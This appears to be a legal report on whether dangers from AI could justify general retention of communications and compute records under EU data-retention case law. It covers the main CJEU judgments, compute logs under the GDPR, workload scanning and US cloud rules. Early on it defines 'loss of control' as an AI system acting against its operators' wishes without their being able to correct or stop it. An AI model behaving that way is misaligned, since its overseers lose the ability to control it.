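# Whether AI catastrophe qualifies as a serious threat to national security under EU data retention case law

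## What does EU law say about ordering everyone's communications data to be kept?

In European Union law, data retention means making telephone companies and internet providers store records of their customers' communications so that the authorities can consult them later. By default, providers must erase or anonymise these records once they no longer need them, mostly for billing. Member states may make exceptions, which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has limited in a series of judgments since 2014. *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020) sets out the widest exception the court still allows, under which a member state that faces a serious threat to its national security may, for a limited time, order providers to keep every user's records.

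The Court of Justice gave terrorism as its example of such a threat. Whether a government could invoke the same exception against dangers from artificial intelligence is a newer question, and the answer may differ for two kinds of danger, uplift and loss of control. Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that an AI system gives a person, beyond what other available tools would give. If a chatbot helps a would-be poisoner no more than a library and a search engine would, it provides no uplift, however alarming its answers look. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The answer may differ because uplift requires a human wrongdoer, whose phone records might help the police, while loss of control may not involve one.

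### What the records reveal

The records in question are traffic and location data, which do not include what people said or wrote. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes traffic data as the type, time and duration of a communication and whatever identifies its recipient. Location data show where the device was, for instance through the position of the phone mast or Wi-Fi hotspot it used.

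Communications data can reveal a person's private life even if nobody reads her messages. Suppose a provider has kept a year of data on a schoolteacher in Ghent. Her phone is near one mast at night and another on term-time days, which reveals her home and workplace within a week. On Sunday mornings it is near a church, but only until March. In April she rings a fertility clinic, then her sister for fifty minutes, then the clinic again. The calls to the clinic continue through the summer and stop after a night when her phone was at a hospital. In October a new number appears in her records, most evenings and usually late. By December the two phones are together at weekends in a town where neither owner lives. Some of the obvious guesses about her may be wrong, but that would not reassure her.

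In 2020 the Court of Justice held that traffic and location data can reveal a person's health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, and that taken together the data provide a profile no less sensitive than the content of the communications. Storing the data therefore interferes with the person's rights even if no official ever looks at them, and access by the authorities is a separate interference. The Court was also concerned that people, including whistleblowers and those bound by professional secrecy, might change their behaviour because they know a record exists.

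### The directive and the Charter

The main statute is the ePrivacy Directive (Directive 2002/58). Its Article 5 makes communications and the related traffic data confidential, so nobody but the users may store them without the users' consent. Article 6 lets providers process traffic data, within limits, for billing, marketing and added services, and requires them to delete or anonymise the data afterwards. A separate but similar rule covers location data.

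Article 15(1) provides an exception that allows member states to restrict these protections by legislation where the restriction is a "necessary, appropriate and proportionate measure within a democratic society". The purposes it lists are national security, defence, public security, and the prevention and prosecution of crime or of unauthorised use of the communications system. It names data retention "for a limited period" as one such measure. The Court of Justice treats the list of purposes as complete, so governments cannot add to it, and has held that the exception must not become the rule.

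Any such law must also respect the rights to private life (Article 7), the protection of personal data (Article 8) and free expression (Article 11) in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 52(1) of the Charter permits limits on these rights that have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest. Nearly all the argument in data retention cases is about proportionality. The judges ask how deeply a measure intrudes on people's rights, then whether its purpose is important enough to justify that intrusion. They also look for some objective connection between the data a state wants kept and the aim it pursues.

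Nine member states, France and Ireland among them, argued that the directive did not apply where national security was at stake, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the directive applies whenever a state imposes a duty on providers, whatever the purpose. It does not apply where a state's own agencies collect communications data without requiring anything of the providers. In that case the limits come mainly from national constitutional law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Tzanou and Karyda (2022), in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, think there are good grounds for this result, but they find the Court's reasoning circular where it tries to reconcile the result with a 2006 ruling on airline passenger data. The result still stands,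 and without it a government could order retention in the name of national security and never have to justify the threat under EU law.

### From *Digital Rights Ireland* to *La Quadrature du Net*

The EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive required providers across the Union to keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years, for use against serious crime. This was general retention (the judgments call it "general and indiscriminate"), meaning that it covered all users, whether or not they were suspected of a crime. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice declared the whole directive invalid. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, the Court did so because the directive did not limit retention by time, place or person, did not properly limit the authorities' access, and did not vary the storage period by type of data.

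The EU has had no common retention law since. In *Towards new EU data retention rules*, González Vidal and Mildebrath report that some member states require a good deal of retention and a few require none. In mid-2026 the European Commission was still considering whether to propose a replacement.

Many national laws outlasted the directive that had prompted them, and the Court of Justice next considered Swedish and British rules. In *Tele2 Sverige v. Post och telestyrelsen* (2016), which also covers the British case *Watson*, it held that a member state may not impose general retention to fight crime. The state may require targeted retention to fight serious crime, meaning that data is kept only about people, places or other categories picked out by objective criteria. In criminal matters, the authorities may consult the data only to fight serious crime, and as a rule only after a court or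 an independent body has approved the request.

According to the Court of Justice's press release *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), some states feared after *Tele2* that they had lost a tool they thought necessary for national security as well as policing. But *Tele2* concerned crime, and the Court did not examine national security as a ground for retention until two judgments on 6 October 2020.

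*Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2020) concerned British law, which required providers to hand traffic and location data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The Court of Justice held that EU law forbids this, even for the sake of national security. *La Quadrature du Net* arose from challenges by French digital-rights groups, Belgian bar associations and others to retention laws in their own countries, under which the data stayed with the providers until the authorities asked for them. The Court repeated that a state may not impose general retention as a standing precaution, but made an exception for a serious threat to national security.

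The Court of Justice had rejected general retention as a means of fighting serious crime because it covers people whose data have no link, even a remote one, with any offence. The Court acknowledged that general retention for national security raises the same problem, since at first sight nothing connects all those users to the threat, but it held that the existence of the threat can itself supply the link. Tzanou and Karyda regard this as a retreat from the earlier judgments that "cracks the door open" to several forms of surveillance and helps to make bulk collection respectable again. The Court's reasoning also makes a retention order depend unusually heavily on the finding that a threat exists, because nothing else connects ordinary users to the order.

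### Which purpose justifies which kind of retention

In the case law after 2020, the more a measure reveals about people, the weightier its purpose has to be. A state acting for a weightier purpose may also use the measures allowed for less weighty ones.

| Purpose | Retention that it can justify |
|---|---|
| National security | General retention of traffic and location data, for a limited time and only in the face of a serious threat |
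| Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Targeted retention of traffic and location data; general retention of the IP addresses from which users connect; for serious crime, also a rapid freeze of data that providers still hold |
| Crime in general and public security | General retention of users' civil identity, such as names and addresses |

Public security, the lesser ground in the lower two rows, covers disturbances and crimes, even grave ones, that do not endanger the state or the basic structures of society. The bottom row exists because a name and an address reveal little about how someone lives. In *Ministerio Fiscal*, a 2018 Spanish case about SIM cards activated in a stolen phone, the Court of Justice had already accepted that police may obtain such details when investigating ordinary offences.

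Mildebrath and González Vidal report that the Court of Justice relaxed one of these limits in 2024, in a second case named after La Quadrature du Net. It allowed general retention of IP addresses for ordinary crime too, provided that the law requires a watertight separation from other data that prevents anyone from assembling a profile. According to the court's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), an adviser to the court has since proposed extending that reasoning to all traffic and location data, but his opinion does not bind the judges.

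The ranking of purposes also limits who can access the data later. As Mildebrath and González Vidal read the case law, the authorities may consult retained data only for the purpose that justified keeping them or for a more important one. Because no purpose ranks above national security, detectives investigating a fraud or even a murder may not consult data that a state holds solely because of a national security threat.

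### The threat test and who applies it

Under the threat test, a member state may order general retention only if it has solid grounds to find that it faces a serious threat to national security, and that this threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body with binding powers must also be able to review the decision, and the order must run for a limited period, which the state may extend if the threat persists.

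In practice, ordering everyone's communications data to be kept takes two steps. Parliament first passes a law that permits such orders and sets clear and precise conditions for them. Later, the government formally finds that the country faces a threat of the required kind. This finding may appear in a decree, a ministerial order or an application to a court. The judgments have no settled name for it, so this report calls it "certification".

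The government of a member state certifies that the threat exists. The European Commission cannot do this on a country's behalf, because national security remains each state's own responsibility. An AI company or a research institute cannot do it either, though any of them might supply evidence. The threat must be to "the Member State concerned", so a government that wished to certify a danger from AI would have to show that the danger reaches its own national security. A general claim that the technology puts humanity at risk would not be enough.

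A government might want such a certification to have phone and internet records available when it looks for people using AI to prepare an attack. A newer purpose would be to defend a requirement that cloud companies keep compute records, which show who rented computing power, how much, when and for what kind of work. Some proposals for governing AI include this requirement because developing the most capable systems takes enormous amounts of computing power, which developers often rent. If the requirement covered every customer, it would resemble the blanket schemes that the Court of Justice has struck down since 2014, and a government would have to defend it on the strongest ground this case law offers, a serious threat to national security. But the judges framed that exception for providers of communications services, and a company that rents out processors is not obviously one of those.

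## Do these rules cover records of who uses computing power?

These rules probably do cover compute records, though mostly through a different statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how companies and most public bodies handle personal data. No court has yet ruled on an order to keep such records. The nearest precedent is the part of *La Quadrature du Net* about companies that host material online, and how far it applies depends on what the records would reveal about users.

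### Orders to companies and collection by the state

A government that ordered cloud companies to keep compute records would probably rely on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, as nine states did without success in 2020. The ePrivacy Directive excludes "activities of the State" in fields such as defence and State security, but the Court of Justice read the phrase as covering what state bodies do themselves, not what they make private companies do. A broader reading would have left Article 15(1), which names national security among its grounds, with no practical effect. The Court accepted that states define their own essential security interests, but did not accept that this frees them from EU law.

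The GDPR supports the same distinction. It does not cover data processing by police and other competent authorities to combat crime and threats to public security, but the Court pointed out that it does cover private parties who process data for those purposes. Article 23 lists national security among the grounds on which a state may restrict people's data rights, which would make little sense if every national security measure fell outside the regulation.

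A decree requiring a cloud company in Dublin to store its customers' usage logs falls within EU law. The government could not avoid this by demanding a live feed instead, because the Court treats a duty to give the authorities access as a duty on the provider too. But the rules would not apply to an intelligence service that estimated a data centre's activity from satellite images of its cooling plant, because the service would be collecting the information itself.

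### The ruling on hosting companies

When the case reached the Court of Justice, French law required hosting companies, which store what their customers put online, to keep data for a year on whoever created the material. The data included names, addresses, passwords, payment details, connection identifiers and the start and end times of each operation. The French court thought that the E-Commerce Directive governed these companies. The Court of Justice replied that this directive does not govern privacy, and that either the ePrivacy Directive or the GDPR must apply. The ePrivacy Directive applies if the service is a communications service, meaning that it consists "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals". Otherwise, the GDPR applies.

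Renting out processors falls under the GDPR rather than the ePrivacy Directive because the customer is paying for computation, even though data travel to her over a network. The EU has since widened the definition of a communications service to include messaging apps, but this doesn't affect processor rental. A large cloud company may also sell private network links or video calls, and it would have to follow the ePrivacy Directive for those services.

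Similar limits apply whether a retention law falls under the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive. Article 23 of the GDPR lets states restrict data rights by legislation if the restriction respects the essence of those rights and is necessary and proportionate to one of the listed aims. The list is longer than the one in the ePrivacy Directive and includes "other important objectives of general public interest". The Court held that its findings on communications data also apply to Article 23, with the necessary changes, and that Article 23 forbids laws requiring hosts to retain personal data generally and indiscriminately.

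The Court's formal answer on hosts contains no exception for national security, but it is better read as including one. The Court had just applied all its findings on communications data to hosts, and those findings contain the exception as well as the prohibition. Without the exception, the answer would forbid general retention by hosts even when a threat had been certified, and would protect a web host's logs more strongly than a phone company's.

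France reads the judgment that way. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2021-1362 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) sorts hosts' records by sensitivity. Hosts keep identity details for five years after the contract ends, payment and account details for one year after the contract ends or the account closes, and technical connection data for a year. They log the time and nature of each operation only if the prime minister orders it, which French law permits when there is a serious threat to national security. So the French orders already bind hosting companies as well as telephone companies.

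It is less clear whether these rules bind a company that rents out AI chips. The EU's Digital Services Act gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, and a customer who trains a model does store data, code and the partly trained model on the company's machines. The French decree is narrower. It covers companies only insofar as they provide services for communicating with the public online, and it requires them to log only operations that create, change or delete content. A research team that rents a thousand chips and publishes nothing may well fall outside the decree, so France would probably need new wording to cover that team. Whether the company counts as a host matters less at EU level, because the GDPR binds any company that processes personal data.

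A government might argue that cloud companies' customer records should be treated like banks'. EU anti-money-laundering law requires banks to identify every customer and keep the records for five years after the customer leaves, and no state has to certify a threat first. The GDPR allows companies to process data when a law requires it, provided that the law serves a public interest and is proportionate. The comparison has some force, since bank records can be very revealing and the Court has never applied the threat test to them. But the French list also included ordinary customer records, such as names and payment references, and the Court still applied its retention case law to the hosts. Neither precedent settles the question for all compute records, so it makes sense to consider each kind separately.

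### What each kind of record reveals

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. A log filed under an account number qualifies if the company can trace the account to a person, which companies that bill their customers can usually do. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice applied this test to data that the authorities could link to a name only at a later stage.

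The definition of personal data may change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to treat data as personal only for a holder who has reasonable means of identifying the person. The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Commission's wording would help an authority that received logs without names more than it would help the cloud company, which knows its customers.

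| Record | Personal data, if the customer is an individual? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Yes | Who rents computing power |
| Payment | Yes | How much she spends, when and by what means |
| IP and connection logs | Yes | When she works, roughly where, and over time some of her movements |
| Chip-hours | Yes, if the company can trace the account | The size and timing of her projects |
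| Signs of the type of work | Yes, if the company can trace the account | Whether she is training a model or running one, and sometimes its subject |
| Prompts | Nearly always | Potentially anything, including her health, politics and marriage |

Customer identity is the easiest case because the Court allows general retention of civil identity data even to fight ordinary crime, so a government would not need to certify anything. The Court's ranking has no separate category for payment details, and France treats them much like account details. Fighting serious crime justifies keeping the IP address from which a user connects, but a full connection log, with times and destinations, records much more and looks like traffic data.

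Records of chip-hours are harder to classify. The time, duration and type of a communication are traffic data, and a log of when each computing job started, how long it ran and what kind of job it was records similar details. France requires providers to keep the time and nature of each operation only when the prime minister has ordered retention. But the Court's strict test rests on the "very precise conclusions" that communications data allow about private life, and records of chip-hours allow few. If the schoolteacher in Ghent rents a processor on four Saturdays to train a program that marks spelling tests, the log shows the dates, the eleven hours of use and the €27 bill, but not her dealings with a fertility clinic, which communications data could reveal.

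The purpose for retaining data must be more serious the more the data reveal. A monthly total of chip-hours should therefore need no certified threat, but a minute-by-minute log stored with IP addresses probably would.

A chip's power draw and the traffic between chips help indicate what type of work is being done. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while answering users' questions produces short bursts of activity. These signals reveal a good deal about a firm's business but very little about anyone's private life. File names can reveal more about people, as with a folder called "HIV patients, Antwerp".

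Even a certified threat would probably not permit a state to have everyone's prompts kept. The exception in *La Quadrature du Net* covers traffic and location data, not content. In *Schrems* (2015), a case about data transfers to the United States, the Court held that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of electronic communications violates the essence of the right to private life, which no aim can justify. No court has decided whether a question typed into a chatbot is a communication in this sense, which is open to doubt because no person receives it. But it would be odd if a record of what someone asked a chatbot about her symptoms had less protection than a record that she rang her doctor.

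The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes three types of cloud service. Infrastructure customers rent processing or storage and install their own operating system, so the provider may see little beyond usage figures and network addresses, and may never see the prompts sent to an AI model running on its chips. Platform customers build and run their applications with the provider's tools. Application customers use finished software, such as an online word processor or (one might add) a chatbot, and the provider handles their content. An order addressed to "cloud companies" without further detail would cover providers of all three types.

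### Customers that are companies

Most of the largest users of computing power are firms, and the GDPR protects only natural persons. A record that a firm used two million chip-hours in March is therefore not personal data. The ePrivacy Directive also protects the legitimate interests of companies that subscribe to a communications service, so a firm has some protection under that directive for its phone records, but none under the GDPR for its cloud usage as such.

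Company accounts still contain information about people. The Premier ministre's decree requires hosts to keep the name, date of birth and birthplace of whoever acts for a corporate customer, and access logs may show which engineer started a job and when. If the customer is a freelance programmer trading under her own name, nearly everything in the file is about her. For information that isn't about an individual, a firm would have to rely on the protection of trade secrets or on its freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter. A government must justify interfering with those too, but no judgment has required it to pass the threat test to do so.

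### Scanning what customers run

A government might care less about old records than about spotting a dangerous job while it runs. It could order cloud companies to scan all workloads for patterns such as a very large training run or software for designing toxins. The closest precedent is a French law that required communications providers to screen all their users' traffic and location data for signs of a terrorist threat, using automated filters specified by the authorities. The screening did not reveal users' identities at that stage.

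The Court of Justice nevertheless held that the filtering was a particularly serious interference, whatever the authorities did with the results, because it covered people without even a remote link to terrorism. A state may order such filtering only under the same conditions as general retention, including the threat test.

The Court also set conditions for the filters:

- The criteria must be specific and reliable enough to pick out people whom one could reasonably suspect of terrorist offences.
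- They may not rest on sensitive traits, such as religion or health, in isolation.
- A human being must re-examine every hit before the authorities take any measure against the person.
- The authorities must regularly check that the criteria and databases are still reliable and up to date.
- They must publish general information about the analysis, and must notify anyone they single out as soon as this no longer endangers their work.

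Human review could be a heavy burden. If a scan covers 400,000 accounts and wrongly flags one in a thousand, reviewers would have to clear 400 innocent customers after each scan.

The condition about suspicion fits AI workloads badly. Training a large model is lawful, so a filter that detects a large training run may identify a customer whom there is no reason to suspect of an offence. A court could adapt the condition and ask whether the filter reliably finds dangerous workloads. It could also decide that a filter fails the test if it identifies no suspects. The judgment supports this stricter view more directly because it refers to individuals and offences.

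Yet some scans would intrude much less than the French one. The French data could show what people had been reading online, which a chip's power draw cannot. A scan limited to such physical signals might not need a certified threat. A scan that opened customers' files would intrude more than the French filters did. The Digital Services Act could also block it, because the Act forbids states to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store.

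This precedent does not cover scanning that a company does on its own initiative, for instance to enforce its terms of use, because no state has ordered it. The GDPR still applies to the personal data involved.

### A broad order and a narrow one

Suppose a cloud company has 400,000 customers and the government wants to know who might be training dangerous AI. Under a broad order, the company would keep a year of records on every customer, including identity, payments, connection logs and the chip-hours of each job. Under a narrow order, it would keep the same records only for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

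Perhaps three of the company's customers could reach that level, and all three would be firms or large institutes. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40 per cent of capacity, performs 4 × 10¹⁴. The run would therefore take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about seven million chip-hours, which is about 3,200 chips working for three months. At €2 per chip-hour, it would cost about €14 million.

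The broad order would cover students, a dental practice and a newspaper that stores leaked documents on rented servers. Almost none of the customers it covers has any connection with dangerous AI, which is the usual problem with general retention. The government would not need to certify a serious threat to national security to have identity details retained, but it probably would for connection logs and detailed usage records.

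The narrow order would count as targeted retention because its criterion is objective and obviously linked to the danger, so the government could defend it without certifying a threat to national security. Most of the records would not be personal data. The government would have to write the list of records and the threshold into the rules. In a pending case on Belgium's retention law, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice, objects among other things that the law sometimes lets providers decide which data they need to retain and lets them extend the storage period, according to the court's press release.

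A practical problem with the narrow order is that the company has to measure everyone's usage to know who crosses the threshold. It already does this for billing, and it can delete small customers' figures once they have paid. A customer who splits one run among twenty accounts is harder to catch, because the company must know that the accounts belong together, and that requires reliable identity details for everyone.

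### Customer-identification rules in the EU and the United States

EU law has no general rule that makes cloud companies verify who their customers are. The AI Act instead requires the developer to notify the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ operations. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, but according to the European Parliamentary Research Service it is meant to address a shortage of computing capacity and dependence on providers from outside the EU. France does not require hosts to collect identity details, but they must keep any they do collect for five years, including false names.

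A member state that wanted to require identification would have fairly good precedents. The Court of Justice has tolerated the retention of civil identity data, and in *Breyer v Germany* (2020) the European Court of Human Rights accepted a German law that made phone companies collect and store the identity of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud infrastructure providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders (Justia, 2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud infrastructure against the country, and compared the checks to those already used in other industries. Providers would also have had to report any dealing with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential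 for malicious cyber activity (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*).

The proposal has not become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy, lists it as proposed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still lists it at the stage after consultation, which closed in April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) by the news agency IANS.

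The United States has, however, had an export rule for the largest foreign customers since 19 November 2026. For years, American export controls had not restricted remote access to computing power, based on a 2009 opinion that the law firm Wiley mentions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a data centre with advanced chips based on American technology supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The bureau's stated reasons include the use of advanced AI to develop more effective weapons of mass destruction and to coordinate cyber-espionage.

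Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, at their usual rating. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and those already supplying such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule's design is much closer to the narrow order than to the broad one, because it targets a few very large corporate users. It also applies wherever the data centre is located. US law may therefore require a European cloud company with American chips to investigate who owns its biggest customers, which no EU rule yet requires.

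## What kind of danger counts as a threat to national security?

A government can order providers to keep everyone's phone records, or detailed usage logs on every cloud customer, only if it identifies a serious threat to national security. A danger does not qualify just because it is likely. Burglaries are certain to happen next year, for example, but they would not qualify. The Court of Justice described the kind of danger that does in paragraphs 135 and 136 of *La Quadrature du Net*, and has since repeated the description with one small change of wording that could matter for AI.

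### What the definition covers

In paragraph 135, the Court of Justice started from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. It linked that responsibility to a state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. The responsibility includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

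The treaty article gives three examples of essential state functions: preserving the state's territory, maintaining law and order, and safeguarding national security. The third doesn't help define national security because it is circular. Running courts, holding elections and collecting taxes are presumably essential functions too. A cyberattack that closed the tax office's website for a weekend would hinder one of these functions without endangering it. An attack that destroyed the population register and its backups could leave the state unable to establish who may vote or draw a pension.

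"Fundamental interests of society" is vaguer and excludes very little. The Court uses almost the same phrase in its case law on free movement, where a member state may restrict a single offender's rights if he poses a serious enough threat to one of those interests. The main limit on the category therefore has to come from the words about destabilising a country.

Those words closely follow the EU's definition of terrorism. Under Directive 2017/541, a killing or a bombing can be a terrorist offence if the perpetrator's aim is to seriously destabilise or destroy a country's fundamental political, constitutional, economic or social structures. Paragraph 135 lists the same four kinds of structure but doesn't mention aims. Under its wording, an activity need only be "capable of" destabilising them.

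Damage to one of the four kinds of structure is enough, because the Court joined them with "or". An attack that erased the account records of a country's main banks could qualify on economic grounds alone. A recession would not qualify, because the preamble to the ePrivacy Directive treats the economic well-being of the state as part of State security only when the activities relate to State security matters.

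The Court also listed society, the population and the state itself as alternatives, so a danger to the population can qualify even if the government would survive it. But the Court presented such direct threats as a particular form of destabilising activity. A poisoner who kills six guests at a wedding threatens those guests, and perhaps guests at other weddings, but not "the population". The Court did not say how many deaths would amount to a threat to the population.

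Paragraph 136 distinguishes all these dangers from threats to public security, the lesser ground. They differ "by their nature and particular seriousness" from the general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones. Several nights of rioting in Lyon would normally be a threat only to public security. Because the nature of the danger matters as well as its seriousness, a government cannot establish a threat to national security by adding up many lesser harms. Road traffic, for example, is not a threat to national security, although about 20,000 people die on the EU's roads each year, far more than terrorists kill in the EU.

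### Why very serious crime does not count

The Court had to defend this distinction within two years. In 2015 an Irish court sentenced a man, identified in the later judgment as G.D., to life imprisonment for murder. The evidence against him included phone data that providers had kept under a 2011 Irish law requiring them to store it for two years. He challenged the law, and the case reached the Court. At the hearing, the European Commission suggested that the gravest crimes could be treated the same way as threats to national security. If the judges had agreed, states could have ordered general retention to solve murders.

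In *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's argument that particularly serious crime could be treated as a threat to national security. It held that the risk of serious offences is general and permanent, whereas a threat to national security presupposes "sufficiently concrete circumstances". Every country has murders every year, so a state that could rely on them could renew its data retention order indefinitely. The Court added that the Commission's approach would create an intermediate category between national security and public security, and would apply the requirements for national security to public security.

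The judges were following the advice of Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who argued in his 2021 opinion in *G.D. v The Commissioner of the Garda Síochána* that only the legislature could add to the directive's list of purposes. He also pointed out that the participants at the hearing had found it hard to define which offences would belong in the new category. Murder presumably would, but it is less clear whether rape or a €40 million fraud would. He thought the Court had already drawn the national security exception too broadly.

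Five months later, the Court gave the same answer to the same argument from the Commission in a German case, *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v SpaceNet AG and Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2022). German law required providers to keep location data for only four weeks and most other traffic data for ten. The Court still found that the law breached EU law, because even a few weeks of data can allow precise conclusions about someone's private life.

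These judgments mean that the gravity of a crime isn't enough to make it a threat to national security, though some crimes, such as terrorism, do threaten it. A gang that murders its rivals over cocaine is a matter for the police, however many it kills. But if the gang kills judges until the courts no longer dare to try its members, it has begun to destabilise a constitutional structure, and a government would have a good argument that national security is at stake. The Court has not ruled on data retention against such a gang.

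Governments have some freedom to decide what endangers them, but they cannot bring a danger within the exception just by calling it a matter of national security. The Court's press release *Avocat général Biondi : l’exclusion des marchés publics pour des raisons de sécurité* (2026) summarises Advocate General Andrea Biondi's opinion in a dispute about public contracts. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Lithuania began to exclude certain firms from tenders, including a car supplier with ties to foreign entities that the authorities considered a threat. Biondi's opinion, which does not bind the judges, is that states alone assess their national security needs, but where EU law governs the field, they must examine the specific facts of each case, act proportionately, give reasons and let the firm go to court.

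### Whether the danger must come from a hostile human being

Terrorists, spies and murderous gangs intend harm, but some dangers, such as a flood or an engineer's carelessness, have no hostile human behind them. The Court has never decided whether such dangers can threaten national security for the purposes of data retention, and its wording supports both answers.

The narrow reading, which requires a hostile actor, relies first on the phrase "prevention and punishment of activities", since a state cannot punish a flood, even if it can try to prevent one. Terrorism, the Court's only example, is also hostile by definition. Finally, Article 15(1) of the ePrivacy Directive explains national security as "State security", an expression that usually brings to mind spies, saboteurs and plotters.

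The change of wording also supports the narrow reading. In the English text of *La Quadrature du Net*, protecting national security "encompasses" preventing and punishing destabilising activities, so it could include other things. In the Irish and German judgments of 2022, the state protects its essential functions and society's fundamental interests "through" that prevention and punishment. Taken literally, this means that protecting national security consists entirely of preventing and punishing such activities.

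Another argument rests on the purpose of the exception. The Court relied on the threat itself to connect ordinary users to a retention order. That makes sense if the threat comes from unknown people who use phones like everyone else, because the records may help to find them. If nobody is plotting anything, there is nobody to find, and it is hard to explain how an ordinary user's calls are connected to the danger.

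Supporters of the wide reading can point first to the order of the Court's sentence, which names the interests the state protects before the activities that might damage them. A population dying of a disease needs protection whether the disease came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an animal. The words "such as" also mark terrorism as an example. If the Court had wanted to require hostile intent, it could have kept the reference to the perpetrator's aim in the EU's definition of terrorism.

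The switch to "through" probably did not narrow the definition. In 2022 the Court cited paragraph 135 and said that it had "already held" the point, so it evidently thought it was repeating itself. Both cases were about crime, and neither required the Court to decide whether dangers without a criminal count. It would be surprising if the Court had narrowed such an important definition in such a case by changing one word without comment.

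The word "punishment" does not always imply an enemy either. States punish negligence, for instance when the manager of a chemical plant ignores the safety rules and poisons a river. This suggests a position between the two readings, on which the danger must arise from something people do, though they need not mean any harm. Running a chemical plant and growing viruses in a laboratory are activities, but an earthquake is not. This is probably the best interpretation of paragraph 135, because it gives effect to every word without adding a requirement of intent that the Court left out.

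The argument from purpose is harder to answer. A judge who took seriously the Court's reliance on the threat as the connecting link might well prefer the narrow reading, even though a government could rightly say that the usefulness of phone records is a separate question for judges to consider when they ask whether the order is necessary.

Elisa Eesti, an Estonian phone company, asked for permission to use hardware and software from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its networks. According to the Court's press release *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026), Tamara Ćapeta advised in a recent opinion that member states may exclude such equipment because the manufacturer poses a risk to national security, provided that the measure is proportionate. The opinion shows that a danger can lie in a piece of technology, but it gives the wide reading little support because the risk comes from the manufacturer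 and not from a machine acting against everyone's wishes.

### Oil, drugs and a pandemic

The Court has said more about dangers without an enemy in cases on the free movement of goods and people, where member states can plead "public security" or "public policy".

In *Campus Oil Limited v Minister for Industry and Energy* (1984), fuel importers challenged an Irish rule that made them buy part of their supplies from the country's only refinery, which the state owned. Ireland wanted to keep the refinery open in case supplies from abroad failed. The Court accepted that such a rule could serve public security, because a modern country's institutions, essential public services and even its inhabitants' survival depend on petroleum. It did not ask who might interrupt the supply. Hospitals would run out of fuel whether the cause was a hostile government, a storm or a commercial dispute.

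*Land Baden-Württemberg v Panagiotis Tsakouridis* (2010) concerned a Greek citizen, born in Germany, whom the German authorities wanted to expel after his conviction for dealing in drugs as part of an organised group. The Court said that a threat to the functioning of institutions and essential public services, or to the survival of the population, may affect public security. This list, like the reasoning in *Campus Oil*, describes what is in danger without specifying who endangers it. The Court then held that organised drug dealing can be intense enough to threaten the calm and physical security of a large part of the population, and so can come within "imperative grounds of public security".

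The pandemic case comes closest to the wording of paragraph 135. In 2020 Belgium banned non-essential travel to and from countries it classed as high-risk, at one point including Sweden, and the travel company Nordic Info sued for its losses. One question was whether Belgium could have reintroduced checks at its internal borders under the Schengen Borders Code, which then allowed them only for a "serious threat to public policy or internal security". The code did not list public health as a ground for such checks. The Commission had proposed including it, but the European Parliament had taken it out.

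Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, in his opinion for the Court of Justice, concluded that a sufficiently severe pandemic is a serious threat to public policy. He reasoned that protecting the population from epidemics is one of the fundamental interests of society and may also be one of the "essential State functions" in Article 4(2) of the treaty. The definition of national security contains both expressions almost word for word.

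In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice upheld pandemic travel bans in principle, as its press release *COVID-19* (2023) reports. It reached the same result on border checks, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-128/22 / Judgment* quotes its finding that the threat from a pandemic such as COVID-19 "corresponds to a serious threat to public policy or internal security". *EU Court of Justice on Travel Bans and Border Controls* criticises the judgment as deferential to national governments. It also describes the Court's review as unusually lax and connects this with the treatment of a health problem as a matter of security.

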